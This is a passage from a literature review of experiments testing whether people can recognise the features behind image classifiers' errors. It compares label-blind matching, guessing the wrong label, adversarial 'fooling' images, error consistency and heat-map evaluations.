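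The pictures also need to be matched for clarity. This can be done by using each picture both to show the feature responsible for an error and to show an active feature that played no part in one. For example, the squares feature is responsible when a teapot on a chequered cloth is classified as a "chessboard". In a misclassified photograph of a dog on a tiled floor, squares may be just as active but have no weight for either of the two breeds involved. If every picture is used equally often in both roles, differences in clarity cancel out.

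| Feature beside the true-class feature | Active on the photograph | Responsible for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-class feature | Yes | Yes |
| Activation-matched control | Yes | No |
| Random control (2021) | Probably not | Almost never |

If annotators also selected the matched control about 70% of the time, the 2021 gap would reflect only activity on the photograph. This would support the claims about recognition and presence, and confirm that a selection carries no information about use. We should expect this result because annotators know nothing about the weights, which can influence their choices only through what the pictures look like.

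If participants selected the predicted-class feature clearly more often, decisive features must look different in some way, perhaps because they tend to depict large objects rather than small details. A selection would then be modest evidence that the model used the feature, though zeroing the feature would remain the proper test. The 2021 result would be weakened most if participants selected the matched control no more often than the random one. That would mean people generally cannot recognise active features and are drawn to the pictures of predicted-class features for some other reason.

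### How far the result reaches

The annotators saw only errors that zeroing one feature corrects, about a quarter of the total. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that erasing concepts one at a time can't reveal when several matter together. Their method searches for minimal sets of concepts, where removing the whole set changes the prediction but removing any smaller part of it doesn't.

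The teapot on polished wood is an example of this. Zeroing any one of three features (the squares, the upright objects or the wood) leaves "chessboard" ahead, but zeroing any two puts "teapot" ahead, so the error has three minimal explanations of two features each. People could be shown pairs of pictures for errors like this, but it isn't clear that they would do as well when no single pattern dominates.

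Majority voting also makes the published gap wider than the gap in individual answers. If five equally confident people voted on each photograph and all the photographs were equally hard, a majority preference of 60.12% corresponds to individual annotators preferring the predicted-class feature about 55% of the time, and the control's 10.58% corresponds to about 25%. The majority rates for selecting the picture at all, 70.70% and 16.63% for the control, correspond to individual rates of roughly 61% and 30%. The photographs surely did differ in difficulty, so these numbers are only rough estimates, but they suggest that one person's answer about one photograph is considerably less reliable than the published gap implies.

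Finally, all the errors came from one adversarially trained ResNet-50 with one sparse decision layer, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks, whose features are harder to recognise.

### Later studies

No published study appears to have replicated the task, in which people are given no class names and match a misclassified photograph to the predicted-class feature, the true-class feature and a control. Two later papers address parts of it.

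Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, also trace errors to individual features, but leave the decision layer unchanged. They find the smallest change in activations that would correct the prediction, then visualise the features that have to change most. Their new visualisations use CLIP to show a feature as it appears within a particular class. In their human test, they told eight computer-vision practitioners the class and asked which of three pictures was easiest to understand. The practitioners chose the new kind 80% of the time and standard feature visualisations 3.75% of the time. The test involved no photographs, so it measured how readable the pictures are and doesn't show whether people can find the pattern in an image. The new pictures would also work poorly in a label-blind task, because the method deliberately makes them look like the named class.

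Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues came closer in *SPADE* (2023). They object that retraining the decision layer, as Wong and colleagues did, produces explanations of a different model from the one that made the error. They instead start with the original network and, for each photograph, remove most of its connections while keeping each layer's output on that photograph close to the original. They then make the visualisation from this thinned network.

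The human study used 100 photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. In each photograph, a heat-map method, Score-CAM, marked the region that mattered most for the true class and the region that mattered most for the predicted class. Participants saw the photograph, both regions and a visualisation for one of the two classes, chosen at random. Without being told either class, they chose the region that better matched the visualisation or declined to answer. Twenty-four volunteers completed 746 tasks.

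| Answer | Standard visualisation | Visualisation from the thinned network |
|---|---|---|
| Same region as Score-CAM | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Declined | 22.9% | 12.6% |
| Same region, among those who answered | 73.6% | 79.9% |

Here 50% is a fair baseline for those who answered, because the visualisation was equally likely to belong to either class. Someone who always picked the more eye-catching region would be right half the time. Participants scored well above that even with standard visualisations, on a network without adversarial training. They also had to say where the pattern was, which the 2021 annotators did not have to do. If the tasks were split about evenly between the two kinds of picture, the improvement from 73.6% to 79.9% could be due to chance, and the clearer benefit of thinning is that fewer people declined to answer.

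The task differs somewhat, though. Each visualisation shows what raises the score of an entire class rather than a single deep feature, so it may well contain a recognisable object. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also combine the results for true and predicted classes, and people may have done much better on the true ones. The correct answers come from Score-CAM, which only estimates what the network relied on, whereas zeroing a feature is an exact calculation.

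They also used only photographs in which the two regions did not overlap. This excludes errors such as mistaking a pier for a suspension bridge, where the same structure would be evidence for both classes, and it favours photographs that contain two separate things. In some of these, the predicted class may correctly name the second thing.

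## Experiments in which people guess the model's wrong label

In the label-blind comparison, annotators never learned the class names. Other researchers have given people the names, told them that the model was wrong, and asked which wrong label it gave. A good score then depends mainly on prior knowledge, and the results show how well people can guess from that knowledge without ever having seen a feature.

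### Errors on ordinary photographs

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) used an ImageNet classifier with 78.67% accuracy. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph the model had misclassified, along with its correct label, and asked them to pick the model's wrong label from five options. Shen and Huang drew the other four options (the foils) at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

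Some workers also saw five saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the prediction. Three were masks that hid all but 20%, 40% or 50% of the image, and the other two were heat maps. In both of Shen and Huang's experiments, these workers were worse at guessing the model's errors than workers who didn't see the maps, though they should have been better if the maps explained the model.

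| Apparent cause of the error | First experiment, no maps | First experiment, maps | Second experiment, no maps | Second experiment, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object resembles another class | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
| The photograph contains another object | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| The two classes look alike | 87% | 71% | 84% | 66% |
| The background suggests another class | 75% | 54% | 59% | 41% |
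| The dataset's label is wrong | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| All photographs | 81% | 73% | 73% | 63% |

The second experiment is better controlled because separate groups of workers judged the same 200 photographs, whereas in the first the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang sorted the errors by eye, so the causes in the table are their judgements, not measurements of the model. Some rows are also based on very few photographs. For example, the row for wrong labels has only six in the second experiment.

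The falls were statistically significant only for look-alike classes and misleading backgrounds. Look-alike classes made up 112 of the 200 photographs in the second experiment and account for nearly all of the overall fall. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be inaccurate, hard to read, or especially poor on photographs that the model gets wrong. The maps may also have distracted people from a good strategy. Someone who sees a whole husky can easily guess "malamute", but this is harder when a mask leaves only an ear and some snow visible. That doesn't explain the fall for misleading backgrounds, though, because a map that highlights the bathroom in a photograph with no shower curtain ought to help people guess "shower curtain".

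The workers saw all the maps on one page and may have overlooked a useful one, so the result is weak evidence about any single method.

### Why the score measures resemblance between classes

The workers without maps guessed the model's wrong label 73% to 81% of the time, although all they knew about the model was that it had made a mistake. They had the photograph, the correct label and their own knowledge of what things look like.

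When the foils are random, people can often pick the model's wrong label just by assuming that it confused two similar things. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dog breeds. If the model mistakes a husky for a malamute, there is about a 60% chance that none of four random foils is a dog. "Malamute" is then the only dog on the list, and anyone who makes that assumption will pick it.

Suppose a second network with different features also called this husky a malamute. The workers would have seen the same photograph, label and options, and given the same answers. Their score therefore cannot depend on which features produced the error. The score measures how much more the wrong class resembles the photograph than four arbitrary classes do. This is mildly informative about the model, because it means most of its errors make some visual sense, but it doesn't show whether people can recognise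 a particular feature.

It also changes the baseline for other experiments. When a study names the classes and uses random foils, an explanation deserves credit only if it raises accuracy above about 75%, not just above 20%, which people can easily exceed without an explanation.

### Images made to fool a network

The malamute is an easy case because the error makes sense. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) used images for which the network's label seems absurd. The main set was 48 "fooling" images, abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had modified until AlexNet, an influential early network, classified them as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. The researchers who introduced such images had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

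Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had named each image and asked them to guess the name. In the first experiment, the options were the machine's label and a random label from the other 47 images. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. In the second, the alternative was the machine's second choice, for example "pretzel" against "bagel" for a round golden blob. In the third, participants saw all 48 labels at once.

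For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many people and how many images were above chance, but not the average agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the averages from the published data.

| Images and options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
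| Fooling images, random foil | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice as foil | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Images like television static, eight options | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
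| Photographs with an altered corner, random foil | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture, random foil | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

Participants in the "What is this?" version named the image without being told about a machine, and they agreed with the network as often as the people who were trying to predict its label. Zhou and Firestone take this as a sign of general agreement between people and machines. A blog post that reanalyses their data, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), points out that participants may have been naming what they saw in every version. If so, the task measures resemblance, as it does with the husky.

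In the photographs with an altered corner, the altered pixels sometimes plainly look like a small version of the object the network predicts, so someone who picks "milk can" may be seeing a small milk can in those pixels.

### What a harder foil changes

Most of the correct answers in the two-option version, where people scored 74%, must have come from rejecting the foil. If people had known the machine's label for some images and guessed on the rest, they would have needed to know it for 48% of the images, because guessing on the other 52% adds 26 points. They should then have found the label at least 48% of the time among all 48 options, but they found it 10% of the time. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so people can choose "bagel" from those two options even if they would not have thought of it unprompted.

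Dujmović and colleagues tested this directly with ten of the images, giving participants four labels to choose from for each. In one condition, the three alternatives to the network's label were random. In the other, the researchers picked alternatives that share the image's obvious visual features. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network classifies as "volcano", these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with the picked ones, where chance was 25% in both conditions. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

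The score measures something different with each kind of foil. With a random foil, it measures whether the machine's label suits the image better than an arbitrary one. With the network's second choice as the foil, it measures whether people rank the two labels in the same order as the network. With foils that people chose for their good fit, it measures whether the machine's label suits the image better than the best alternatives people can find.

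The last test can be unfairly hard. If an experimenter picks alternative labels that look right to them, other people will favor those labels too, which can push agreement with the machine below chance even if its label is a reasonable description. This happened in another of Dujmović and colleagues' experiments, which used images that fool at least nine of ten networks. They acknowledge this danger, and that near-chance agreement when people choose among four selected labels does not imply near-chance agreement when they choose among all 1,000. The network's second choice is a more neutral alternative, but they doubt that it is a strong one, because when a network gives its first choice 99% confidence, its confidence in the remaining labels differs very little.

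Shen and Huang used random foils, which are easy to rule out. If the foils had been "Eskimo dog" and "Norwegian elkhound", workers would have needed to know which northern breed this particular model tends to predict. The random control feature in the label-blind comparison is also easy to rule out, which is another reason to use a control matched on activation.

### What pooled rates hide

A pooled rate combines all participants' answers about all images, so the same rate can result from a weak ability on every image or from a strong ability on a few images and no ability on the rest. Suppose people choosing between two labels pick the network's label 60% of the time. They might do so at that rate on every image, or they might always pick it on one image in five and guess on the others (20% plus half of 80%).

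The number of people who score above chance doesn't show how much each person agrees with the network. In the 48-label experiment, chance is one match in 48, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network. The actual figures, 88% and 90%, are far higher, but they are compatible with very little agreement per person. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

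The blog post applied a stricter criterion and counted only people whose score was statistically distinguishable from guessing. For the experiment with the network's second choice as foil, this reduced the share from 91% to 31.3%. The drop doesn't show that most participants were guessing, because both figures are about what we would see if everyone had the same modest ability. If every participant had a 61.6% chance of agreeing with the network on each of the 48 images, more than 90% of them would match it on over half the images, but fewer than 30% would reach the 32 matches needed for statistical significance. The strict count is low mainly because 48 trials per person are too few to detect such a modest ability reliably.

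The rate varied between images by more than chance would plausibly explain, and the average of 61.6% describes few of them well. Fourteen of the 48 images were at or below 50%. Each image received about 180 answers, so almost none would have fallen that low if they had all shared the 61.6% rate.

Agreement was also uneven in the 48-label data. Dujmović and colleagues found that it was not clearly above chance for 21 of the 48 images. It was highest for an image of a chain-link fence that looks like a chain-link fence. When the researchers ranked the labels for each image by how many people chose them, the network's label came ninth on average.

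Since images differ this much, an experimenter's choice of images can decide the result. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five fooling images for a category looked most like it and which looked least like it. New participants then chose a label for each of these images from the network's label and randomly chosen alternatives. Their agreement with the network was well above the 25% chance level for the images rated most similar and significantly below it for those rated least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", agreement fell from 75% to about 17% when the researchers used a different image, according to their published response to reviewers.

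A favourite answer can also distort rates for particular labels. In the experiment with handwritten digits, participants saw digits altered to make a network misread them, and chose which other digit the network had answered. The blog post shows that people chose "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever the network had answered. This habit produces high scores on images the network read as an 8 and low scores on the rest, which the average alone does not reveal. If the network's answers are spread evenly over the digits, a preference for "8" cannot by itself raise the average from 11% to 16%, so there were probably some real matches.

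A study of this kind should therefore report the average, the spread across people and the rate for each image. The main figures from the label-blind comparison are also pooled, so they don't show whether most of the features were fairly recognisable or some were obvious and others unrecognisable. A rate for each feature would show this.

### The dispute over the averages

Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a more reliable guide to machine errors than most people had thought. Dujmović and colleagues conclude from the same data and their own experiments that people and networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways.

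Zhou and Firestone do not seem to have published a separate reply, but the journal released the peer reviews along with the critique. Firestone is listed as a reviewer, and one set of comments defends the 2019 study from an author's point of view. The reviewer argues that the study aimed to refute the claim that these images are meaningless to people. The reviewer compares this to the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose weight, even if each loses only a pound. The reviewer adds that average agreement remains above chance in every one of the original experiments, and that the original paper had already shown that harder foils lower the score.

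Dujmović and colleagues reply that the inventors of fooling images claimed only that unrecognisable ones can exist, and noted that some are recognisable once the label is known. They also object that Zhou and Firestone went beyond the modest conclusion by taking the result with second-choice foils as evidence that people appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

Above-chance agreement with the network's labels refutes the claim that people see nothing relevant in these images as a group. But shared colour or curvature is enough to produce such agreement, so it does not show that people have found the pattern the network relied on.

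### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Dujmović and colleagues also made images by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until AlexNet or ResNet-18, another standard network, was more than 99% confident of a chosen class. Participants saw three such images with photographs of the class and tried to pick the image that contained it. They scored at chance overall and did not score significantly above chance on any single image.

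The reviewer accepts this result but attributes it to the limits of human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone (2018) had argued similarly in their preprint that people cannot be expected to detect thousands of minute changes to pixels, some too small for a monitor to display, and that their failure need not reflect how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because some attacks change an object's colour or pose in ways that anyone can see. The reason matters less to an experimenter who wants people to identify a feature, because the network responds to something that people do not recognise, whether the eye or the mind is responsible.

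In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that many such patterns are real regularities in the data. They called a pattern non-robust if it helps predict the class but a tiny change to the image can spoil it. In one experiment, they altered training images imperceptibly so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the wrong class the network had been made to predict, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still did well on ordinary test photographs. It must therefore have learned patterns that people overlook and that also occur in unaltered images.

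Dujmović and colleagues describe a cruder case, in which researchers added a single pixel to small photographs to indicate each one's category. Networks trained on these photographs classified them by the pixel and ignored everything else. The pixel is present in the image and the network uses it, but people would most likely not recognize it as the feature responsible, because people looking for a visual match between two pictures don't pay attention to a single pixel.

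A feature may have contributed to an error even if annotators do badly at matching it to a photograph. The label-blind comparison largely avoided this problem because it used an adversarially trained network, which relies less on features that people have trouble recognizing.

People who fail to name or match a pattern may still be slightly sensitive to it, however. Dujmović and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and became slightly more likely to report the class that the alteration was meant to suggest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that subtle alterations influence people as well as networks. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) argues from experiments on adversarial speech that comparisons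 can underestimate the overlap between human and machine perception, because people cannot report much of what they perceive.

### Whether people and models make the same errors

People can guess a model's error without making it themselves. Shen and Huang's workers, for example, could see that the husky was a husky. Other studies give people and models the same classification task and compare their mistakes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, stress that agreement on individual images is a much stricter test than equal accuracy, since two observers can both be right 80% of the time and fail on different images.

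The usual measure is error consistency. If $c_{obs}$ is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A value of 0 means that a person's errors overlap with the model's no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same images. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, the values for people and models range from 0.15 to 0.45. Suppose that a person and a model are each right on 80 images out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4 images. At a value of 0.15 they would both be wrong on about 6, and at 0.45 on about 11. The person would therefore still be right on about 9 to 14 of the 20 images that the model gets wrong.

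Error consistency values are estimates from limited data, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) measures how uncertain they are. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *LAION-C* collected one human answer per image, so its data cannot show whether two people would agree on the same image.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, group the distortions in an existing set of photographs by how much they lower human accuracy, then compare people's errors with those of other people and of models. One person's errors predict another person's better than they predict almost any model's, and no model comes close to the human level of agreement overall. The ranking of models by similarity to people also depends on how difficult the images are. Convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50,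 resemble people more than vision transformers do under mild distortion, but less under severe distortion. Models trained on both images and text are the most consistently similar to people.

Error consistency does not take into account which wrong label each observer gave, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often a person and a model choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. Under mild distortion, several models agreed with people almost as much as two people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues infer that some images contain a "false lead" that leads people and models to the same wrong class, which implies some overlap in the visual features they use. On such images, people may well recognise the pattern behind a model's error because it misleads them too. The models compared, from VGG and ResNet to CLIP and BLIP, are all several years old, so current models may share more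 or fewer of these false leads with people.

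## Experiments that show rival explanations with the class names hidden

In Shen and Huang's study, people knew the correct label and had to guess the wrong label the model had predicted. Other researchers hide the class names, show people the model's evidence for one class or several competing classes, and ask which prediction is right. The label-blind comparison didn't test whether people could judge correctness, because nobody asked its annotators whether the model had made a mistake.

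### What each safeguard blocks and misses

Hiding class names stops people from choosing "husky" just because they see a husky. Kim and colleagues did this by replacing the names of bird species with labels such as "Species 45". But people can still recognise the husky, and they may favour the heat map that covers the dog most neatly, whatever class it is for. The pictures in an explanation can also reveal the class. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) makes synthetic pictures of a classifier's features with an image generator whose prompts start out as the class names. A picture made this way may well show a recognisable member of the class, in which case hiding the name achieves little.

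Choosing categories that lay people don't know also stops participants from using knowledge of which classes are easy to confuse. Few people know, for example, which gulls look like a kittiwake. But if an explanation contains pieces of training photographs, a participant can still pick the species with the most similar plumage and so classify the bird without learning anything about the model. The results may also not apply to people who know the categories, and Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would use bird experts.

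A third safeguard is to balance the trials so that the model is right on half of them, as Hase and Bansal did. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked people to predict a classifier's answers and balanced the trials this way for two of their three datasets. People who always name the true class then score 50%, but someone who notices that a husky looks unusually wolf-like may guess that the model misclassified it, and will score above 50% without understanding how the model works.

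Balancing also makes errors much more common than normal, so a person who assumes the model is usually right would do well outside the experiment but badly in it.

### Convincing evidence for the wrong bird

Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation in 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers (950 people in all). Grad-CAM makes a heat map of the regions that raised a class's score. BagNet is a classifier that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heat maps show the scores it actually adds. ProtoPNet compares regions of the photograph with stored pieces of training photographs, called prototypes. ProtoTree also uses prototypes but arranges them in a decision tree.

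In the agreement task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was right.

| Explanation and photographs | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
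| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing (last column), which is the study's best-known result. The average for right predictions was 71%, so the explanations did help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, but only slightly.

Kim and colleagues attribute the 60% to confirmation bias, the tendency to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation. Their experiment can't quite show this, because no group judged predictions without explanations. They left that group out because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no relevant information. That is true, but the group's answers would have shown how often people call a prediction right by default. If that rate is also about 60%, the explanations didn't create the trust. The small gap between the columns doesn't depend on the default rate,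 so it is the more secure finding.

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four classes side by side and tried to choose the one for the true class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the two heat-map methods, they also chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

| Explanation and photographs | True class found, model right | True class found, model wrong | Model's class found, model wrong |
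|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | – | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

Kim and colleagues summarise people's accuracy on this task as about 40%, close to the average of the ten figures for finding the true class. But accuracy depended heavily on whether the model was right. When it was wrong, people found the true class only 29% of the time on average. With 50 participants per study, only one of these results, 32.0% for BagNet on birds, is clearly better than guessing.

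Grad-CAM's results on birds are the most informative. When the model was wrong, participants identified the class it had predicted more than half the time, about twice the chance level, but they were no better than chance at finding the true class. The maps evidently showed which species the model favoured, since Kim and colleagues had scaled them together so that stronger evidence looked more intense, but they didn't show that the model was mistaken.

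On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues repeated the task with the photograph's true label displayed, in case people were unsure which of several objects mattered. Showing the label didn't help. With Grad-CAM, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% on right predictions and from 30.0% to 27.2% on wrong ones. They suggest that the label may have led people to favor maps that outlined the named object well, although a good outline is not a reliable sign of a correct prediction.

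Given these results, a match in the label-blind comparison shows only that the annotator found a resemblance. An annotator who matches the picture of squares to the tablecloth could match it just as well to a chessboard that the model had classified correctly. So the 60% of photographs for which annotators preferred the predicted-class feature doesn't measure how often they detected errors.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each region was to the prototype the model had matched it with. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own similarity scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, it was negative but not statistically significant. So in these two models, a region that strongly activates a prototype may not look much like it to a person. But the figures come from simplified versions of the explanations, and Colin and colleagues object to such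 simplification because complexity can make an explanation useless.

### Why evidence for an absent class can look good

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for part of the problem. The paper studies models such as CLIP, which turn images and words into lists of numbers and compare the lists. Many heat-map methods for these models take a word and mark the image regions that match it. If the photograph contains a dog but no sheep, the map for "sheep" often highlights the dog.

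Suppose that a map depends linearly on the word's list of numbers, which holds at least approximately for many methods. Let $V_{\text{dog}}$ and $V_{\text{sheep}}$ be the two maps, and $\theta$ the angle between the two words' lists, each scaled to length 1. The list for "sheep" then splits into a part that points in the same direction as "dog" and a remainder at right angles to it, and the map splits in the same way:

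$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{remainder}}$$

The map for the absent animal therefore contains a weakened copy of the map for the present one, unless the cosine is zero. Bilgiç and colleagues computed the cosine for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names and found that it was never zero and averaged 0.59. The rest of the absent animal's map can cancel the copy, but often doesn't. With one method, the maps scored 65.7 out of 100 for overlap with the object's true outline when the word named that object, and 59.5 when it named something absent.

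Their remedy is to remove the shared part from the word's list before making the map. They tested it by showing 200 people a heat map without the word behind it and asking them to choose one of two objects in the photograph or "none of them". People chose correctly more often with the corrected maps, so some of their difficulty had come from the maps rather than from careless looking.

Much the same arithmetic applies to an ordinary classifier, with the weights of the decision layer in place of the words. If "pier" and "suspension bridge" have similar weights on the same features, heat maps for the two classes will look alike. The score that Wong and colleagues used to pick features largely avoids this, because it subtracts one class's evidence from the other's and shared evidence cancels out. Their annotators therefore had a better chance of seeing two different patterns than people who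 compare heat maps. But the subtraction doesn't make the evidence for the wrong class look less convincing.

### Learning to predict a model that is wrong half the time

Colin and colleagues removed the explanations before the test, so participants didn't have to judge them. Participants first studied five photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without heat maps, so a map couldn't reveal the answer. They did this three times. Each person belonged to only one group, and one group saw maps of generally eye-catching regions, unrelated to the model. Of 1,150 people recruited, about 240 per dataset passed the screening.

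The table shows accuracy averaged over the three tests.

| Training material | Huskies and wolves | Two leaf families | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps of eye-catching regions | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Best of six heat-map methods | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |

Colin and colleagues deliberately biased the classifier for huskies and wolves so that it relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. Three of the six methods produced significant improvements, and Grad-CAM did best. Three methods also helped with leaves, where the researchers relied on people's ignorance of botany instead of explicitly controlling for prior knowledge. None helped with the foxes, a pair of ImageNet classes that a standard ResNet-50 often gets wrong.

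On the two balanced datasets, 50% is too low a baseline, because people without explanations scored about 60%. They may have learned from the examples or been able to tell which animals looked atypical. Colin and colleagues treat any score above 50% as a sign that people partly understand the model's rules, which seems too generous. Their main measure is sounder because it divides each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations.

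They suspect that the maps failed for the foxes because a heat map shows which part of an image influences the model but not which property of that part matters. Highlighting the snow behind a husky is enough to reveal the rule, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether their length, shape or colour matters, and both species have ears. In support, they found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is suggestive, but the comparison covers only three datasets, and the only naturally occurring failures among them come from one pair of fox species.

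Feature visualisations are meant to supply the missing information about what the feature is, so the result doesn't count against them. But it does suggest that people will most easily understand errors caused by something large and visually distinct, like the tablecloth under the teapot.

### More recent versions

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (*EPIC*, 2025) use explanations closer to the pictures in the label-blind comparison. They recombine the last-layer features of a trained network so each responds mainly to one kind of thing, and adjust the decision layer so the predictions stay the same. They show the features that contributed most to a class, each with training photographs that activate it strongly. In each of two studies, 60 people per dataset answered 20 questions.

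In the first study, people judged whether a prediction was right. On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7% of the right predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones. On birds, they accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones (70.6% versus 61.1%).

In the second study, participants saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and had to say which class it had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, where chance was 50%. Both differences from chance are statistically significant but small. If people knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew the answer about 14% of the time on ImageNet and 10% on birds. Borycki and colleagues don't report these figures separately for images the model misclassified.

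In a pilot study with 33 participants, Tomczyk and colleagues adapted both of Kim and colleagues' tasks to bird photographs. They compared four methods, with 99 trials per method in each task. One was their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, which calculates each part's contribution from that part's pixels alone. Participants saw explanations for four unnamed species and chose the one they thought belonged to the true species. The instructions warned them that the model could be wrong.

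Like IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer are classifiers that explain their answers through parts of the image. Participants found the true species in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. Only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was statistically significant.

Tomczyk and colleagues also report how often people chose the model's predicted class, whether or not it was right, so we can calculate how often they chose it when the model was wrong. With IsoPartFormer, people chose the predicted class in 51 of 99 trials. The percentages imply that 28 of these were among the 49 trials in which the model was right, so the other 23 were among the 50 in which it was wrong. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

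| Method | True species chosen, model right | True species chosen, model wrong | Model's wrong species chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 57.1% | 30.0% | 46% |
| Grad-CAM | 49.0% | 32.0% | 28% |
| ProtoViT | 54.0% | 24.5% | 39% |
| PDiscoFormer | 30.0% | 20.4% | 37% |

Each figure is based on only about 50 trials, so the margins of error are at least 11 percentage points. When the model was wrong, none of the rates for finding the true species was clearly different from 25%, but the 46% is clearly above it. With three of the four methods, people looking for the true species chose the model's mistake more often than the right answer. They chose the mistake most often with the method designed to reflect the model's evidence most accurately. This makes sense, because if the evidence favours the wrong species, an accurate explanation of that evidence will also favour the wrong species.

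The same participants also judged single explanations. They accepted 43% of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, 56% with ProtoViT, 59% with IsoPartFormer and 76% with PDiscoFormer. The average is 59%, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found with different participants and mostly different methods.

Like IsoPartFormer's explanations, the predicted-class features in the label-blind comparison are guaranteed by the model's arithmetic to have mattered to the answer. That guarantee evidently doesn't help people notice that the answer is wrong. To find an error, a person needs some independent knowledge of the right answer, which these experiments take away.

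### When an explanation changes what people see

An experiment with a classifier that sorts images into "baseball" and "not baseball" suggests that an explanation can also affect how people judge the image itself. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people whether each of 60 images was about baseball, and then what the classifier would answer. After the first 20 images, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features according to the classifier. The researchers chose images whose neighbours often belonged to the other category.

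Seeing the neighbours improved people's predictions of the classifier's answers. In the last block of 20 images, people who saw them predicted 14.3 answers correctly, against 12.8 in the control group. However, the classifier was right on 14 images in every block, so 14.3 is only slightly better than the 14 that anyone would have scored by always assuming the classifier was right.

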